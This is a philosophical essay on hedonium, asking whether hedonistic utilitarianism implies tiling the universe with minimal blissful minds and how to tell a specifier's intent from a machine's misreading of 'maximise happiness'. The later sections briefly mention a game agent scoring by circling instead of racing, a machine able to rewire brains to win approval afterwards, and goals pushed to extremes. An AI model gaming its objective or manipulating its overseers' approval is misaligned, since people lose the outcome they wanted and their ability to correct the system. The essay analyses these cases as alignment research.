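Some hedonists also think that pleasures differ in quality. Crisp (2003), in a workshop draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, imagines a woman who enjoys both cold lemonade and *Pride and Prejudice*, and who thinks no quantity of lemonade could make up for losing the novel. If she is right, a machine should fill the universe with minds that can enjoy Jane Austen rather than with lemonade drinkers. The hedonium would still be uniform, because the machine should find the mind that can do this with the fewest resources and make as many of those as possible.

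### Do we already want hedonium?

Hedonium isn't good just because a theory implies it. People who think it would be good often complain that their opponents imagine it poorly. Carlsmith (2022), who isn't a hedonist, agrees in *Against meta-ethical hedonism*. He thinks it's foolish to dismiss optimal pleasure as something like a lab rat on a heroin drip. He writes that it would seem "something of sublimity and energy and boundlessness" to anyone who could feel it.

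This is a fair correction, but it describes the most intense pleasure, while hedonium is the pleasure produced most efficiently, and the two might be very different. If mild contentment took few enough resources to produce, hedonium would consist of enormous quantities of it.

Some defenders of hedonium claim that most of us already want it without realising it. They appeal only to our own preferences, not to objective moral facts. They say each moment of experience has a valence, a number that is higher the more we would want to live that moment again. They think an outcome's total valence is what we ultimately care about, and that we reject hedonium because we confuse valence with things that usually accompany it.

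They compare us to a man from a country where every banknote is worth one dollar. He has always judged piles of money by their size, which has always worked. If someone offers him a large pile of $1 bills or a small pile of $100 bills, he may well choose the large one, and even have trouble understanding why this is a mistake.

These defenders say our attachment to human beings is a confusion of this kind. If our descendants evolved over a million years into a new species, smarter and happier than we are, most people would care how those descendants' lives went. This suggests that we value consciousness more than membership of our species.

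The defenders make a similar argument about variety. Suppose you can spend ten seconds on a beach, or five seconds on the beach and five at a waterfall, and every second is equally good. Many people would choose to see both. The defenders suspect these people imagine a small thrill when the scene changes and add it to a total that already includes it. Without this double counting, they think, we should prefer even a lifetime of perfect bliss in front of a blank wall to a happy, varied middle-class life of the same length.

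The point about double counting is a good one, because people find it hard to imagine a repetitive experience without imagining being bored by it. In *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, Rawlette (2010) similarly argues that our intuitions don't always adjust when someone merely stipulates that a consideration is irrelevant.

But the comparison with money is less convincing. The man can read the bills in the two piles and change his mind, because he cared about size only as a sign of value. No similar check exists for hedonium. If someone fully accepts that the person facing the wall is in bliss and still prefers the ordinary life, the defenders suggest that some other confusion remains. They may be right about that person, but if they treat every preference for something besides valence as a confusion, no preference could count as evidence against their view.

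Their definition of valence also assumes part of what they want to prove. If valence measures how much we want to live a moment, then we want high-valence moments by definition, but it doesn't follow that these are the most pleasant ones. A scientist might rather relive an exhausting day on which she made a real discovery than a much more pleasant day spent facing a wall.

### From complete descriptions to sums

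The same defenders also try to prove that value adds up moment by moment. They first assume that if we prefer one outcome to another, some difference between the outcomes must explain why. They then assume that a complete account of everyone's experiences is a complete account of reality, just as one can describe a cell completely in either biological or chemical terms. On these assumptions, any reason for preferring an outcome must lie in the experiences it contains. They conclude that the value of an experience can't depend on which other experiences accompany it, since this would require some further fact outside the experiences, and that the value of the whole is therefore the sum of the values of the moments.

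The last step doesn't follow. Whether two experiences are alike is not a further fact outside them, just as anyone with a complete list of the notes in a melody can tell whether it repeats itself. Take two outcomes, each with four moments that have a valence of 5. In one, all four moments are the same view of a beach. In the other, they are a beach, a waterfall, a joke and a song. Both outcomes have a total valence of 20. Now consider this rule:

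value = total valence + 2 × (number of different kinds of experience)

The beach scores 22 and the mixture scores 28, so the rule favours variety. It is consistent with both assumptions because it uses only facts about the experiences.

Even people who care only about valence don't have to add it up. They could average it, in which case 100,000 equally good loops would be no better than one. To get a simple sum, the defenders need to assume that an experience contributes the same value whatever else exists. This assumption is reasonable, but someone who values variety rejects it.

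To add valences, we also need to measure how much better one moment is than another, including when different minds experience them. Knowing which moments we prefer isn't enough. Suppose we would rather live moment C than moment B, and B than A. We could give A, B and C valences of 1, 2 and 3, or of 1, 2 and 100, and both sets would fit that ranking. But two moments like B are better than one like C under the first set, and much worse under the second.

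The assumption that experience describes everything is also doubtful, since most of the universe doesn't seem to experience anything. Even accepting it might not help, because if experiences captured every physical fact, they would also capture whether the scientist's discovery was real, and she could still prefer a real one.

### Introspection and disagreement

Academic hedonists have tried to show that we have better evidence for the value of pleasure than for the value of anything else. Sinhababu (2024), in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, admits that hedonism is counterintuitive but thinks moral intuition has a terrible record.

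Sinhababu's argument begins with moral disagreement. If morality is objective, whenever two people disagree about a moral question, at least one of them is wrong. People have disagreed about slavery, revenge, sex and the treatment of animals. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and this is a minor event on the way to a happy ending. Many societies have considered genocide a duty. The processes that produce most moral beliefs must therefore produce many false ones, so Sinhababu thinks we should keep only moral beliefs that come from an unusually reliable process.

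He knows of just one, which he calls phenomenal introspection: paying attention to an experience and noticing what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that the experience of yellow is bright. Someone enjoying a meal can notice in the same way that the pleasure is good. If other people have the same experience, it must have the same intrinsic features, so their pleasure is good too. We can't learn by introspection that freedom or friendship is good, because they are not just experiences.

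Sinhababu predicts that hedonism will feel wrong even to people who know it is true, just as an optical illusion looks the same after someone explains it. If he is right, we should expect to feel uncomfortable with hedonium whether or not it is good.

You can accept much of this without becoming a hedonist. Some apparent moral disagreements come from different beliefs about the facts. Sinhababu replies that people often adopt those beliefs to justify moral views they already hold, as when racists decide that the people they oppress are less intelligent. This is plausible in many cases, but he admits that nobody can precisely measure how much moral disagreement there is or how much his argument needs.

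It is also unclear how much we can conclude about other possible goods. *The epistemic argument for hedonism* concludes only that we should doubt, rather than deny, that anything besides pleasure is good. In a shorter essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu goes further and concludes that pleasure is probably the only good thing. He compares introspection to Galileo's telescope, which people had good reason to trust about the moons of Jupiter because it was reliable about distant objects on Earth. But seeing moons around Jupiter gave Galileo no reason to think that planets too far away for his telescope had none. Similarly, if we have no reliable way to detect other goods, our failure to detect them is only weak evidence that they don't exist.

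Introspection also can't show that we should tile the universe with hedonium, because nobody experiences the total amount of pleasure. I can notice that my pleasure is good, but not that two people's pleasure is twice as good as one person's. Sinhababu treats it as a conceptual truth that an outcome is better, in at least one respect, if it contains more goodness. But caring about average pleasure instead of total pleasure doesn't seem incoherent, so a hedonist who distrusts moral intuition has to explain how we know that adding up pleasure is correct.

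Pearce makes a related claim about pain. In his postings on HedWeb, he argues that agony is inherently disturbing, and doubts that any mind could fully understand it and remain indifferent. He doesn't think masochists are an exception. Painful rituals release natural opioids in their brains, and a drug that blocked these opioids would stop them from enjoying the rituals.

### Feeling good and being good

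Carlsmith thinks that arguments from introspection confuse two meanings of "good". Saying that pleasure feels good describes an experience, while saying that it is good usually means that there is reason to promote it. In his example, a nihilist, who believes that nothing matters, agrees that pleasure feels good and that nobody could be mistaken about this, but can still ask why anyone should promote it.

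If goodness is something beyond the natural world, we don't seem able to detect it by introspection. Carlsmith imagines a world where goodness belongs to eating bricks instead of to pleasure. Pleasure would still feel the same there, and we would still judge it good. A hedonist could reply that we have a special faculty for perceiving goodness, but then other people could claim to perceive the wrongness of violating someone's autonomy. Carlsmith describes a witness who is sure the pleasure of his hot bath is good, and equally sure it is wrong to kidnap his neighbour and give her more pleasure against her will. He has no introspective reason to keep the first belief and drop the second.

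Some hedonists avoid this problem by saying that goodness and pleasure are the same thing, so anyone who notices pleasure has noticed goodness. But Carlsmith points out that we would need a reason to accept this, and more introspection can't provide one. Rawlette, for example, thinks our concept of goodness comes from the way pleasure feels, but feeling pleasure doesn't put someone in a special position to judge where the concept came from.

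Sinhababu also identifies goodness with pleasure, and he does give a further argument. He starts with the idea that something is good if it should please every possible being with moral feelings. He says that a feeling is as it should be when it is accurate, like a visual experience that matches what is there. So he needs something that makes pleasure accurate for everyone, which rules out the usual causes of pleasure because they vary from one being to another. He suggests that feelings can represent things by sharing their character, as when I feel sad in sympathy with a friend and my sadness correctly represents hers. Pleasant feelings such as hope and delight would then accurately represent pleasure, whoever had them.

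This is the kind of reason Carlsmith asks for, but it is a controversial theory of what feelings represent. If I hope that an innocent prisoner will go free, I seem to be hoping for justice, and it would be odd if my hope were accurate only to the extent that her release will increase pleasure. More importantly for the argument from evidence, we can't confirm the theory just by noticing what pleasure is like, so hedonists have to defend it with the same kind of contestable philosophical argument that their opponents use.

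Carlsmith objects to the idea that hedonists have a source of moral knowledge that everyone else lacks. He isn't trying to show that hedonism is false, and he says there are interesting arguments for it.

### Explaining away the recoil from hedonium

Another way to defend hedonism is to explain why people would reject it even if it were true. The philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer do this in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a defence of the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick. According to Schultz's review of the book, they conclude that pleasure, or desirable consciousness, is the most plausible candidate for the only intrinsic good.

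They think an intuition is most reliable when it seems self-evident after careful reflection, other careful thinkers independently agree with it, and it can't plausibly be explained as the product of a process that doesn't track the truth. They use the last condition mainly against egoism, since evolution would favour creatures who gave special weight to their own interests whether or not they had reason to. They think impartial concern for everyone is different, because we can recognise it by reasoning. We may have evolved the ability to reason because it helped us survive, but it also lets us discover truths that don't help us survive, such as those of advanced mathematics.

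A hedonist could extend this to hedonium. Exploring new places, forming alliances and caring about their families helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, so we would probably dislike a universe without novelty or relationships even if it lacked nothing of value. However, evolution also explains why we like pleasure, which rewards eating and sex. Sinhababu replies that our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of introspection, which evolved to be accurate. This reply works only if introspection reveals that pleasure is good, not just that it feels good, so it is open to Carlsmith's objection.

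Many careful thinkers reject hedonium, so it also does badly on the condition that such thinkers agree. Schultz notes that Sidgwick's basic principles require us to promote the good impartially but don't define the good. Identifying it with pleasure is an additional step that may not be self-evident.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer are more cautious about comparing populations of different sizes by their total pleasure. They call Sidgwick's proposal to maximise the total straightforward and consistent, but concede that it has a deeply counterintuitive consequence. In its defence, they cite the psychologist Joshua Greene's suggestion that we can't intuitively grasp very large numbers and barely distinguish 100 million people from 10 billion. This may explain why we fail to appreciate how much pleasure a universe of hedonium would contain, but not why many people would find even a single bliss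 loop a poor substitute for a life.

Crisp's defence of hedonism applies to a single life. He suspects that we value accomplishment partly because early humans rewarded successful hunters with food and status. He also asks why Mozart's achievements should matter more than those of a mouse who excels by the standards of mice. He then imagines someone who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries and acts virtuously, but never enjoys any of it. He doubts that her life is any good for her.

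Many people will share this doubt, but it shows at most that a good life requires pleasure. Yudkowsky could agree with Crisp about the joyless scientist, since he thinks a discovery needs someone to take joy in it. The example gives no reason to think pleasure would be enough without the discovery.

Crisp also defends less than the hedonium argument needs. He is a hedonist only about what is good for individuals, and he allows that a universe might have aesthetic or moral value as well. His account of pleasure has also changed. In the 2003 draft, a pleasure is an experience that someone wants because of how it feels. The published version, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2006), defends the traditional view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. The later account could make hedonium simpler, because the feeling might be enough and each piece of hedonium would not have to want its own experience,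 as the earlier account requires.

The 2003 draft includes a choice much like the one between a human life and a bliss loop. An angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels mild pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Crisp thinks a hedonist can choose Haydn's life because Haydn's pleasures are much better in quality. The angel then offers to change the soul's desires so that it will want the oyster's pleasures much more strongly than anything in Haydn's life. Crisp says hedonists must then accept the unwelcome conclusion that the oyster's life would be better for the soul.

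## The case that hedonium follows from hedonism and shows hedonism to be false

Someone who can't believe that the oyster's life would be better, whatever the soul desires, can turn Crisp's concession into an argument against hedonism. Critics use hedonium in the same way:

1. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, a universe of hedonium is better than one in which the same resources support rich and happy lives.
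2. It isn't better.
3. So hedonistic utilitarianism is false.

These critics accept the hedonist's derivation of hedonium but conclude that hedonism is false. Unlike people who call hedonium perverse, they blame the goal the machine was given rather than its interpretation of that goal. Better engineering might prevent a perverse instantiation, but it can't help a specifier who has chosen a false theory.

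Defenders of hedonium deny the second premise, and some try to explain why we would find it convincing even if it were false. If the argument succeeds, it shows only that some part of hedonistic utilitarianism is wrong, not which part. The theory combines the claim that only pleasure is good with rules for adding pleasure across minds and over time. Older versions of the argument help to identify which part is wrong, because they concern a single life and involve no adding across minds.

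### The life of a mollusc

The oldest version doesn't depend on how long the life lasts either. In Plato's *Philebus* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would be willing to spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures. Protarchus says he would, and that he would need nothing else. Socrates then asks him to imagine that life without mind, memory, knowledge or true opinions. Protarchus could not remember past pleasures, think that he was enjoying himself now, or work out that he would do so later. Socrates says this would be the life of a mollusc or an oyster, and Protarchus has no answer.

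Socrates also describes a life of perfect knowledge without any pleasure or pain. Protarchus wouldn't choose that either, and he thinks everyone would prefer a life that combined pleasure and knowledge. They had already agreed that the good must be sufficient, so that anyone who has it needs nothing more. It follows that neither pleasure nor knowledge is the good, though both can belong to a good life.

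A bliss loop comes close to the life Socrates describes. The recorded mind may think and remember within its minute, but it keeps nothing from one replay to the next. Hedonists can answer part of the argument. A cat can presumably enjoy a warm spot without thinking that it is enjoying it, so losing such thoughts need not reduce pleasure. Protarchus may be imagining a life that lacks the pleasures of memory and anticipation, but Socrates stipulated that its pleasures were the greatest ones. If Protarchus keeps this in mind and still wants his memory back, he wants it for something besides pleasure.

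### A million years against a longer oyster

The British philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart thought an oyster-like life could be better than any human one. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, describes how McTaggart compared a million years of rich human life with a much longer life that has very little consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. Suppose the human life is worth 1,000 units a year and the oyster's is worth 0.001. The human life is worth a billion units in total, which the oyster's life matches after a trillion years. After a million trillion years, the oyster's life is worth a million times as much as the human one.

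McTaggart admitted that many people would choose the brilliant human life, but he thought they would be making a mistake. Broad, in *Examination of McTaggart's philosophy*, reports his two explanations for the mistake. People can imagine a difference in quality much more easily than a difference between two enormous lengths of time. They also care too little about events in the very distant future, such as the annihilation that ends the human life.

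McTaggart wasn't a hedonist, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John M. E. McTaggart* describes him as a pluralist who gave love a special place among the goods. He reached his conclusion by adding values up. In *The Individualism of Value* (1908), he argued that the values within a whole remain separate and that adding them gives a mere aggregate. So people can reach the oyster conclusion without hedonism, and a hedonist who dislikes it could blame the addition rather than hedonism.

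Broad doubted that value grows in proportion to time. He suggested that even a state that never varies might gain less value with each extra year and approach a limit. One of his formulas is

v(t) = V × t / (t + b)

where v(t) is the value of the state after time t, V is the limit, and b is the time it takes to reach half the limit. If V is 100 and b is 10 years, an oyster's life is worth 99 units after 990 years and never reaches 100. It could never be better than a human life worth 1,000.

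This stops one very old oyster from outweighing the human life, but it doesn't stop hedonium from doing so. Under the same formula, a thousand oysters that live for one year each are worth about 9,091 units in total, while a single oyster that lives for a thousand years is worth 99. If value levels off within each life, a machine built to maximize the total across lives would do better by creating many short lives than a few long ones.

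Broad also thought a life could get value from its pattern over time. It wasn't obvious to him that a billion years as a moderately happy oyster would be better than fifty years of brilliant human life. He compared the human life to an opera and the oyster's to a single note on a tin whistle. Anyone who agrees with him about patterns must deny that a life's value is just the sum of the pleasure in its moments, because the same moments could be arranged in a better or worse pattern.

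Kraut prefers to say that some goods belong to a higher order, so that enough of one is better than any amount of a lower good. A student who writes C papers is worse than one who writes A papers, however many more papers the first one writes. He thinks we know this about human goods from experience and don't need an explanation, but hedonists who distrust moral intuition will probably want one.

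Kraut rejects the oyster's life but still holds that well-being consists entirely of experiences. He thinks pleasure is only one ingredient of a good experience. If you were excited to hear an orchestra with a unique sound, and someone gave you the pleasure of the concert without the sound, you would be deeply disappointed. He therefore has a reason to reject hedonium that contains pleasure and little else. It is less clear that he could reject hedonium that replays the experience of someone absorbed in a great painting. He thinks the best experiences draw on memory and on abilities that take years to develop, but a machine could copy a mature mind, including its memories, and replay its best minute.

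### Haydn's inventor changes sides

Crisp first published the story of Haydn and the oyster in a 1997 book about John Stuart Mill, as a problem for hedonists. His oyster feels roughly what a human feels when floating very drunk in a warm bath. Mill had tried to answer this kind of objection by saying that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Critics reply that if Haydn's pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, the oyster's pleasure should still outweigh them if it lasts long enough. If Haydn's are better because they are nobler, the critics argue, then nobility is a second good and Mill has abandoned hedonism.

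Saunders, in *J. S. Mill's Conception of Utility*, argues that quality and quantity are independent properties of pleasures, and that people can trade one for the other as they do when choosing wine. He thinks this view is compatible with hedonism and lets Mill answer Crisp. But if quantity can make up for quality at any fixed rate, a long enough oyster life is still better than Haydn's. For Haydn's life to remain better however long the oyster lives, extra years of mild pleasure would have to count for less and less.

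Crisp himself later defended hedonism about well-being, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons and the Good* notes. In the 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered*, he suggests that our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's explains why we resist the oyster's life, even for the soul whose desires the angel has changed. Unfortunately for hedonists, the altered soul is the better model for hedonium, because a machine that designs minds from scratch can give them whatever desires are easiest to satisfy.

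### Pleasure as a proxy for happy lives

Some recent critics think that utilitarians who hope to fill the future with happy people, whether in bodies or in computers, confuse happy lives with pleasure. At the moment, only humans and other organisms feel pleasure. Their lives extend through time, and people also form memories, make plans and revise their beliefs. To increase the amount of pleasure in the world, you have to improve the life of some such creature, so pleasure is a good proxy for happy lives.

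The proxy could fail once engineers can produce pleasure without a life around it. The critics imagine simulating a man from just before he proposes to his girlfriend until he hears her say yes. Simulating the whole relationship would take far more computation, so a machine built only to maximize pleasure might leave it out and run the proposal on a loop.

Giving simulated people company might also take too much computation. In an online game, 100 players who are far apart each need one connection to the server. If they gather in one place, each player's actions have to reach the other 99, which makes 9,900 updates. Simulated people who knew each other would likewise have to keep track of each other, so solitary people might produce more pleasure for the same computation, even if each was somewhat less happy.

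The critics then suppose that the most efficient pleasure is that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. In that case, hedonistic utilitarians would have to fill the universe with copies of that experience. The critics think a mildly satisfied Socrates would be better than any number of these butterflies.

Nobody knows whether butterflies would be efficient, but the critics say this doesn't matter. They compare a hedonist to someone who thinks gross domestic product (GDP) is what fundamentally matters. This person could say that GDP would never rise while everyone became miserable, since GDP and welfare go together. But if they agree that raising GDP would be pointless in a country where this did happen, they already care about welfare and value GDP only as a sign of it.

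In the same way, one possible case in which pleasure and happy lives don't go together would refute hedonistic utilitarianism, even if that case never occurred. The theory ranks all possible outcomes by their net pleasure, so a single wrong ranking makes it false. A proxy, by contrast, has to work only in situations we actually face.

This reasoning is sound. It shows that people who think the butterflies would be worse can't save hedonism with optimistic predictions about engineering. But it doesn't show that the butterflies would be worse, so someone who thinks they would be better can accept the whole comparison with GDP and remain a hedonist.

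The critics' test also creates a problem for anyone who thinks having a life is what matters. If the life of Crisp's joyless novelist is worthless to her, then having a life is not enough without pleasure. This leads back to Plato's conclusion that a good life needs more than one ingredient.

### Accepting the butterflies

A hedonist can consistently accept that the butterflies would be better, though the critics find this absurd. But accepting it means giving up a popular way of making the future sound appealing. Utilitarians often describe trillions of worthwhile lives, and people picture friendships, art and exploration. Hedonists can't promise any of these, because they want whatever produces the most pleasure.

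The critics also worry that utilitarians are too used to treating their disagreements with ordinary morality as improvements. Many utilitarians think people who refuse to kill one person to save five care too much about their own moral purity. These utilitarians might come to see a concern for happy lives as another sentimental attachment. This is a reasonable worry about giving utilitarians control of the future, but it doesn't show that their theory is false.

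Some hedonists expect a more attractive result. They think a mind's capacity for pleasure grows faster than the resources it uses, so the best future would contain vast, interconnected minds with very rich experiences. Suppose a mind that uses r units of resources feels r^k units of pleasure, and that 100 units are available:

| Value of k | Pleasure in one large mind | Pleasure in 100 small minds |
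|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,000 | 100 |

If k is greater than 1, hedonium might be a single large mind. If k is less than 1, hedonium consists of the smallest minds that can feel pleasure. Nobody knows k, and the GDP comparison applies here too. Hedonists who like the large mind still have to say which outcome would be better if k were 0.5. So do hedonists who would hesitate to build hedonium because they are unsure of their theory, since their caution doesn't change what the theory implies.

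### Requiring pleasure to be part of a life

Hedonists could amend their theory so that pleasure has value only within something reasonably like a human life. The looped proposal and the butterflies would then have no value, however pleasant they were. The critics agree that this amendment would answer their argument.

But it is doubtful that the amended theory is still hedonism. If two experiences feel exactly alike, but one occurs during an ordinary life and the other in a mind that exists for one minute, the amended theory implies that only the first has value. Since both contain equal pleasure, the difference in value must come from the life around the first. The critics suspect that whatever explains this difference is valuable in its own right.

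A hedonist could reply that a life is only a condition for pleasure to be good, as oxygen is a condition for a match to burn. Crisp's 2003 draft places a similar condition on desire. He asks why wanting a friendship can't make it good for us if wanting an experience can. He answers that something must be both an experience and liked to be good for someone. He thinks this isn't arbitrary because hedonism begins with the intuition that only conscious experience matters to well-being. That intuition doesn't justify requiring a life, because an experience within a life and one outside it are equally conscious.

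The amendment also has strange consequences. If a life requires beliefs and plans, the pleasures of some animals may no longer count. Pain is a bigger problem, because if it also matters only within a life, there would be nothing bad about filling a galaxy with minds that exist for one minute in agony. If pain matters outside a life but pleasure doesn't, hedonists need to explain the difference.

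A machine would also look for the thing that counts as a life and uses the fewest resources. In the earlier example, it could spend 1,000,000 units of resources on ordinary simulated lives and get 10,000 units of pleasure. Suppose the smallest acceptable life takes 50 units of resources and contains 8 units of pleasure. The machine could build 20,000 such lives and get 160,000 units of pleasure. Each would have the required memories and plans, and they could all be identical. The amendment rules out bliss loops, but a universe of tiny copied lives might disturb people almost as much.

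### What if only lives can feel pleasure?

Hedonists could instead keep their theory and argue that pleasure can't exist without something like a life. Perhaps nothing can be conscious unless it has beliefs and desires and is aware of itself as lasting through time. Socrates hints at this when he says a mindless Protarchus wouldn't know whether he was enjoying his pleasures. If pleasure requires a complex mind, a machine that correctly maximised it would have to build beings more like us.

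The critics reply that hedonists would be staking the value of the future on a claim about consciousness that might be false. They suggest making the life requirement part of our values instead, to get the same result without the risk. This is strange advice for a convinced hedonist, who would want to find out whether small, simple minds could feel great pleasure and, if so, build them.

The comparison with GDP may also fail because a country can clearly have a high GDP and miserable people, whereas pleasure without a life may be impossible in the way a four-sided triangle is. If so, simple minds can't feel bliss, and hedonists don't have to rank outcomes in which they do. The critics' argument therefore requires pleasure without a life to be possible. This seems plausible, since a newborn baby appears to enjoy milk without thinking about its future. But far more happens in a newborn's mind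 than in a one-minute recording of bliss, so the example doesn't show how little a mind needs in order to feel pleasure.

### For whose sake pleasure matters

Replacing pleasure with another good might not avoid the problem. Utilitarians who want to satisfy preferences could create minds with easily satisfied preferences and no preference to go on living. A machine could satisfy one of these minds, switch it off and start another. Perhaps the mistake is to treat minds as containers for value and then look for the kind that takes the fewest resources to fill.

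The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell separates this issue from the question of what well-being consists of. A utilitarian can care about well-being as such and value people because they contain it, a view Chappell calls utility fundamentalism. He recommends the alternative, welfarism, on which a utilitarian cares about individuals and values well-being because it makes their lives better. *Value Receptacles* (Chappell 2015) develops a form of utilitarianism meant to answer the complaint that utilitarians treat people as mere receptacles of value.

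In *Constitutive Instrumentality*, Chappell (2018) discusses Seth Lazar's objection that the first view, which values total well-being for its own sake and each person's well-being only as a means to it, is a straw man. Lazar argues that nobody could hold this view, because total well-being is everyone's well-being taken together. But people can still treat the parts of the total as interchangeable or as mattering individually. If you swap one $20 bill for another, you have no reason to miss the first, but if you can save only one of two drowning children, you have reason to grieve for the other even if you did as much good as possible.

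Welfarists therefore have reason to grieve for everyone whom hedonium would replace, but they may still have to build it. If each bliss loop contains somebody whose life can go well, those individuals matter too, and there could be vastly more of them than of us. A welfarist could avoid this conclusion by denying that the loops contain anyone, or by denying that we have reason to create new individuals for their own sake. Both replies are compatible with the view that pleasure is the only thing good for anyone.

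Chappell is most drawn to objective-list theories, which can more easily than hedonism hold that something is good only for the right kind of being. Someone might say that knowledge is good for a person but not for a language model. It is harder to explain why a minute of bliss would be good for a person but not for an exact copy who exists only for that minute.

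## How to tell a misreading from a correct result

Whether hedonium is a misreading depends on whether it matches what the specifier wanted the specification to express. Of two identical galaxies full of hedonium, one might exist because somebody wanted people to be happy, and the other because a hedonist wanted exactly this. The first would be a misreading and the second wouldn't, but you couldn't tell which was which by inspecting the galaxies, just as you can't tell whether an English sentence is a mistranslation without looking at the original.

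That could mean several things, and people who disagree about hedonium often have different ones in mind.

### Four standards of faithfulness

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and their values. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, still treats targets of this kind as distinct. For hedonium, four standards matter most:

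- The words: an outcome is faithful if it satisfies the specification as written.
- The specifier's intention: an outcome is faithful if it fits what the specifier had in mind when they gave the machine its goal.
- The specifier's informed reflection: an outcome is faithful if the specifier would endorse it with full relevant information and time to think.
- Moral truth: an outcome is faithful if it is what morality really requires, whatever anyone thinks.

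The weakest standard is whether a result fits the words of the instruction. Gabriel mentions an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It met this standard by going round in circles forever, scoring highly without finishing the race.

*Intended goal* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the second standard. If a programmer wants "worthwhile happiness" but the machine makes tiny smiley faces, worthwhile happiness was still the intended goal, even if the programmer could not have put it into words. But a hedonist and a critic of hedonism may disagree about which happiness is worthwhile.

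Gabriel defines values by what an individual or society believes, so they are different from moral truth. He doesn't think designers should try to identify the true moral theory and build it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory captures the whole truth. Even if one did, its supporters probably couldn't convince everyone else, so they would be imposing it on people who reasonably disagreed.

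But a specifier can still ask for moral truth, and should then expect surprises. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer asks what we would say if the right thing turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards. If people asked for something other than moral truth, whether the outcome is morally right affects whether they should welcome it, but not whether it is what they asked for.

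Two of Gabriel's targets, revealed preferences and interests, are less useful here. Nobody has ever had to choose between hedonium and a galaxy of people, so nobody's behaviour shows which they prefer. Hedonists and their critics disagree about what is in a person's interest, so each side would apply that standard and reach the verdict it started with.

### Two people with the same request

Suppose Anna and Ben each tell a machine to maximise happiness. Anna wants people to be happy, and has never considered what a machine might do with a galaxy. Ben is a convinced hedonist who expects and wants his machine to build hedonium. Both machines build hedonium, and the hedonium really feels enormous pleasure.

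| Standard | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Faithful, if "happiness" can mean pleasure | Faithful, if "happiness" can mean pleasure |
| Intention | Misreading | Faithful |
| Informed reflection | Misreading, unless reflection would lead her to want hedonium | Faithful, unless reflection would change his mind |
| Moral truth | Right if hedonistic utilitarianism is true | Right if hedonistic utilitarianism is true |

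Ben's machine did what he intended, so under Bostrom's definition the result isn't a perverse instantiation. That remains true even if hedonism is false and Ben has caused the worst disaster in history.

The choice of definition matters more for someone like Clara, a hedonist who has never worked out what her theory implies. If hedonium would delight her, it isn't perverse by Bostrom's definition. But *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for readers of his book, says that the machine does what you ask in "unforeseen and destructive ways". By that definition, hedonium would be perverse even though Clara got what she wanted.

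Soares (2015) says in *The Value Learning Problem* that perverse instantiation happens because the goal leaves out something that matters, not because the machine deliberately misinterprets it. Quoting Stuart Russell, he explains that a system whose objective depends on only some variables will often push the others to extreme values, which may be disastrous if people care about one of them. Anna's and Ben's specifications both leave out friendship and freedom, so in each case the machine reduces both to zero, but Ben cares about them only as sources of pleasure. The extreme result is therefore evidence of a misreading only if we already know what the specifier cared about.

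Wolf-Brenner thinks it is unfair to say someone violated your intentions when your request was vague. If you ask for a sandwich and someone who doesn't know you are a vegetarian brings you ham and cheese, he doesn't think they have violated your intentions. He is right that they aren't to blame. But you still haven't got the sandwich you wanted, and Anna still hasn't got the future she wanted, even if we don't blame her machine.

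Anna and Ben are easy cases because we know what they intended. Clara's case is harder because she says she is a hedonist but may have meant something richer than pleasure, and we need some way to find out.

### Describing the outcome in advance

The most obvious test is to tell Clara what the machine is going to build and ask whether she wants it. If she understands the plan and says yes, it is hard to call the result a misreading. She has to answer before the machine acts, because a machine that can rewire brains could easily make her approve afterwards.

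Her answer may depend on how we describe the plan. We could tell her that the machine will create more joy than all of humanity has ever felt and that nobody will suffer again, or that it will kill everyone she loves and replace them with copies of a one-minute recording. Both descriptions might be accurate. Gabriel notes that people's desires and ethical beliefs vary with how a choice is described. If Clara accepts the first description and rejects the second, even after hearing both, we should probably conclude that her intention wasn't settled.

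We also can't describe outcomes that nobody has thought of. Soares calls these "unforeseen maximums", because the highest-scoring outcome may be one nobody considered. In one experiment, researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by repeated variation and selection, to make an oscillating circuit. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. The researchers could have asked for approval of every design they could imagine and still left this one out. Clara can consider hedonium only because somebody happened to think of it.

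Other plans might be impossible to explain. Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters. They build enormous anteater farms and release the animals beside ant colonies to spear them, but some of the anteaters eat a lot of ants first. The ants would presumably hate this arrangement if they understood it, but they can't grasp what an anteater farm is. We might be equally unable to understand a superintelligence's plans.

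This is less of a problem for hedonium, since ordinary words can convey most of what a bliss loop is. But they can't convey what the greatest possible pleasure is like, so Clara could understand the plan and still have little idea how good it would feel.

A refusal is also hard to interpret. Clara may refuse because hedonium isn't what she meant by happiness. Or she may have meant pleasure, but given up hedonism when she realised what it implied. Mathematicians sometimes give up axioms in the same way, when someone derives a theorem they can't believe, even though the derivation may be correct. Clara's refusal would be a strong reason to turn the machine off, but we couldn't tell from it whether the machine had misread her or she had changed her mind.

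### Giving the specifier more information

If Clara objects to hedonium, we can check whether she would still object if she knew more. If she says the minds would get bored, she should drop that objection once she understands that hedonium wouldn't include any boredom that made it less pleasant. But if she says nobody would have any friends, she may well be right, and learning more won't remove the objection.

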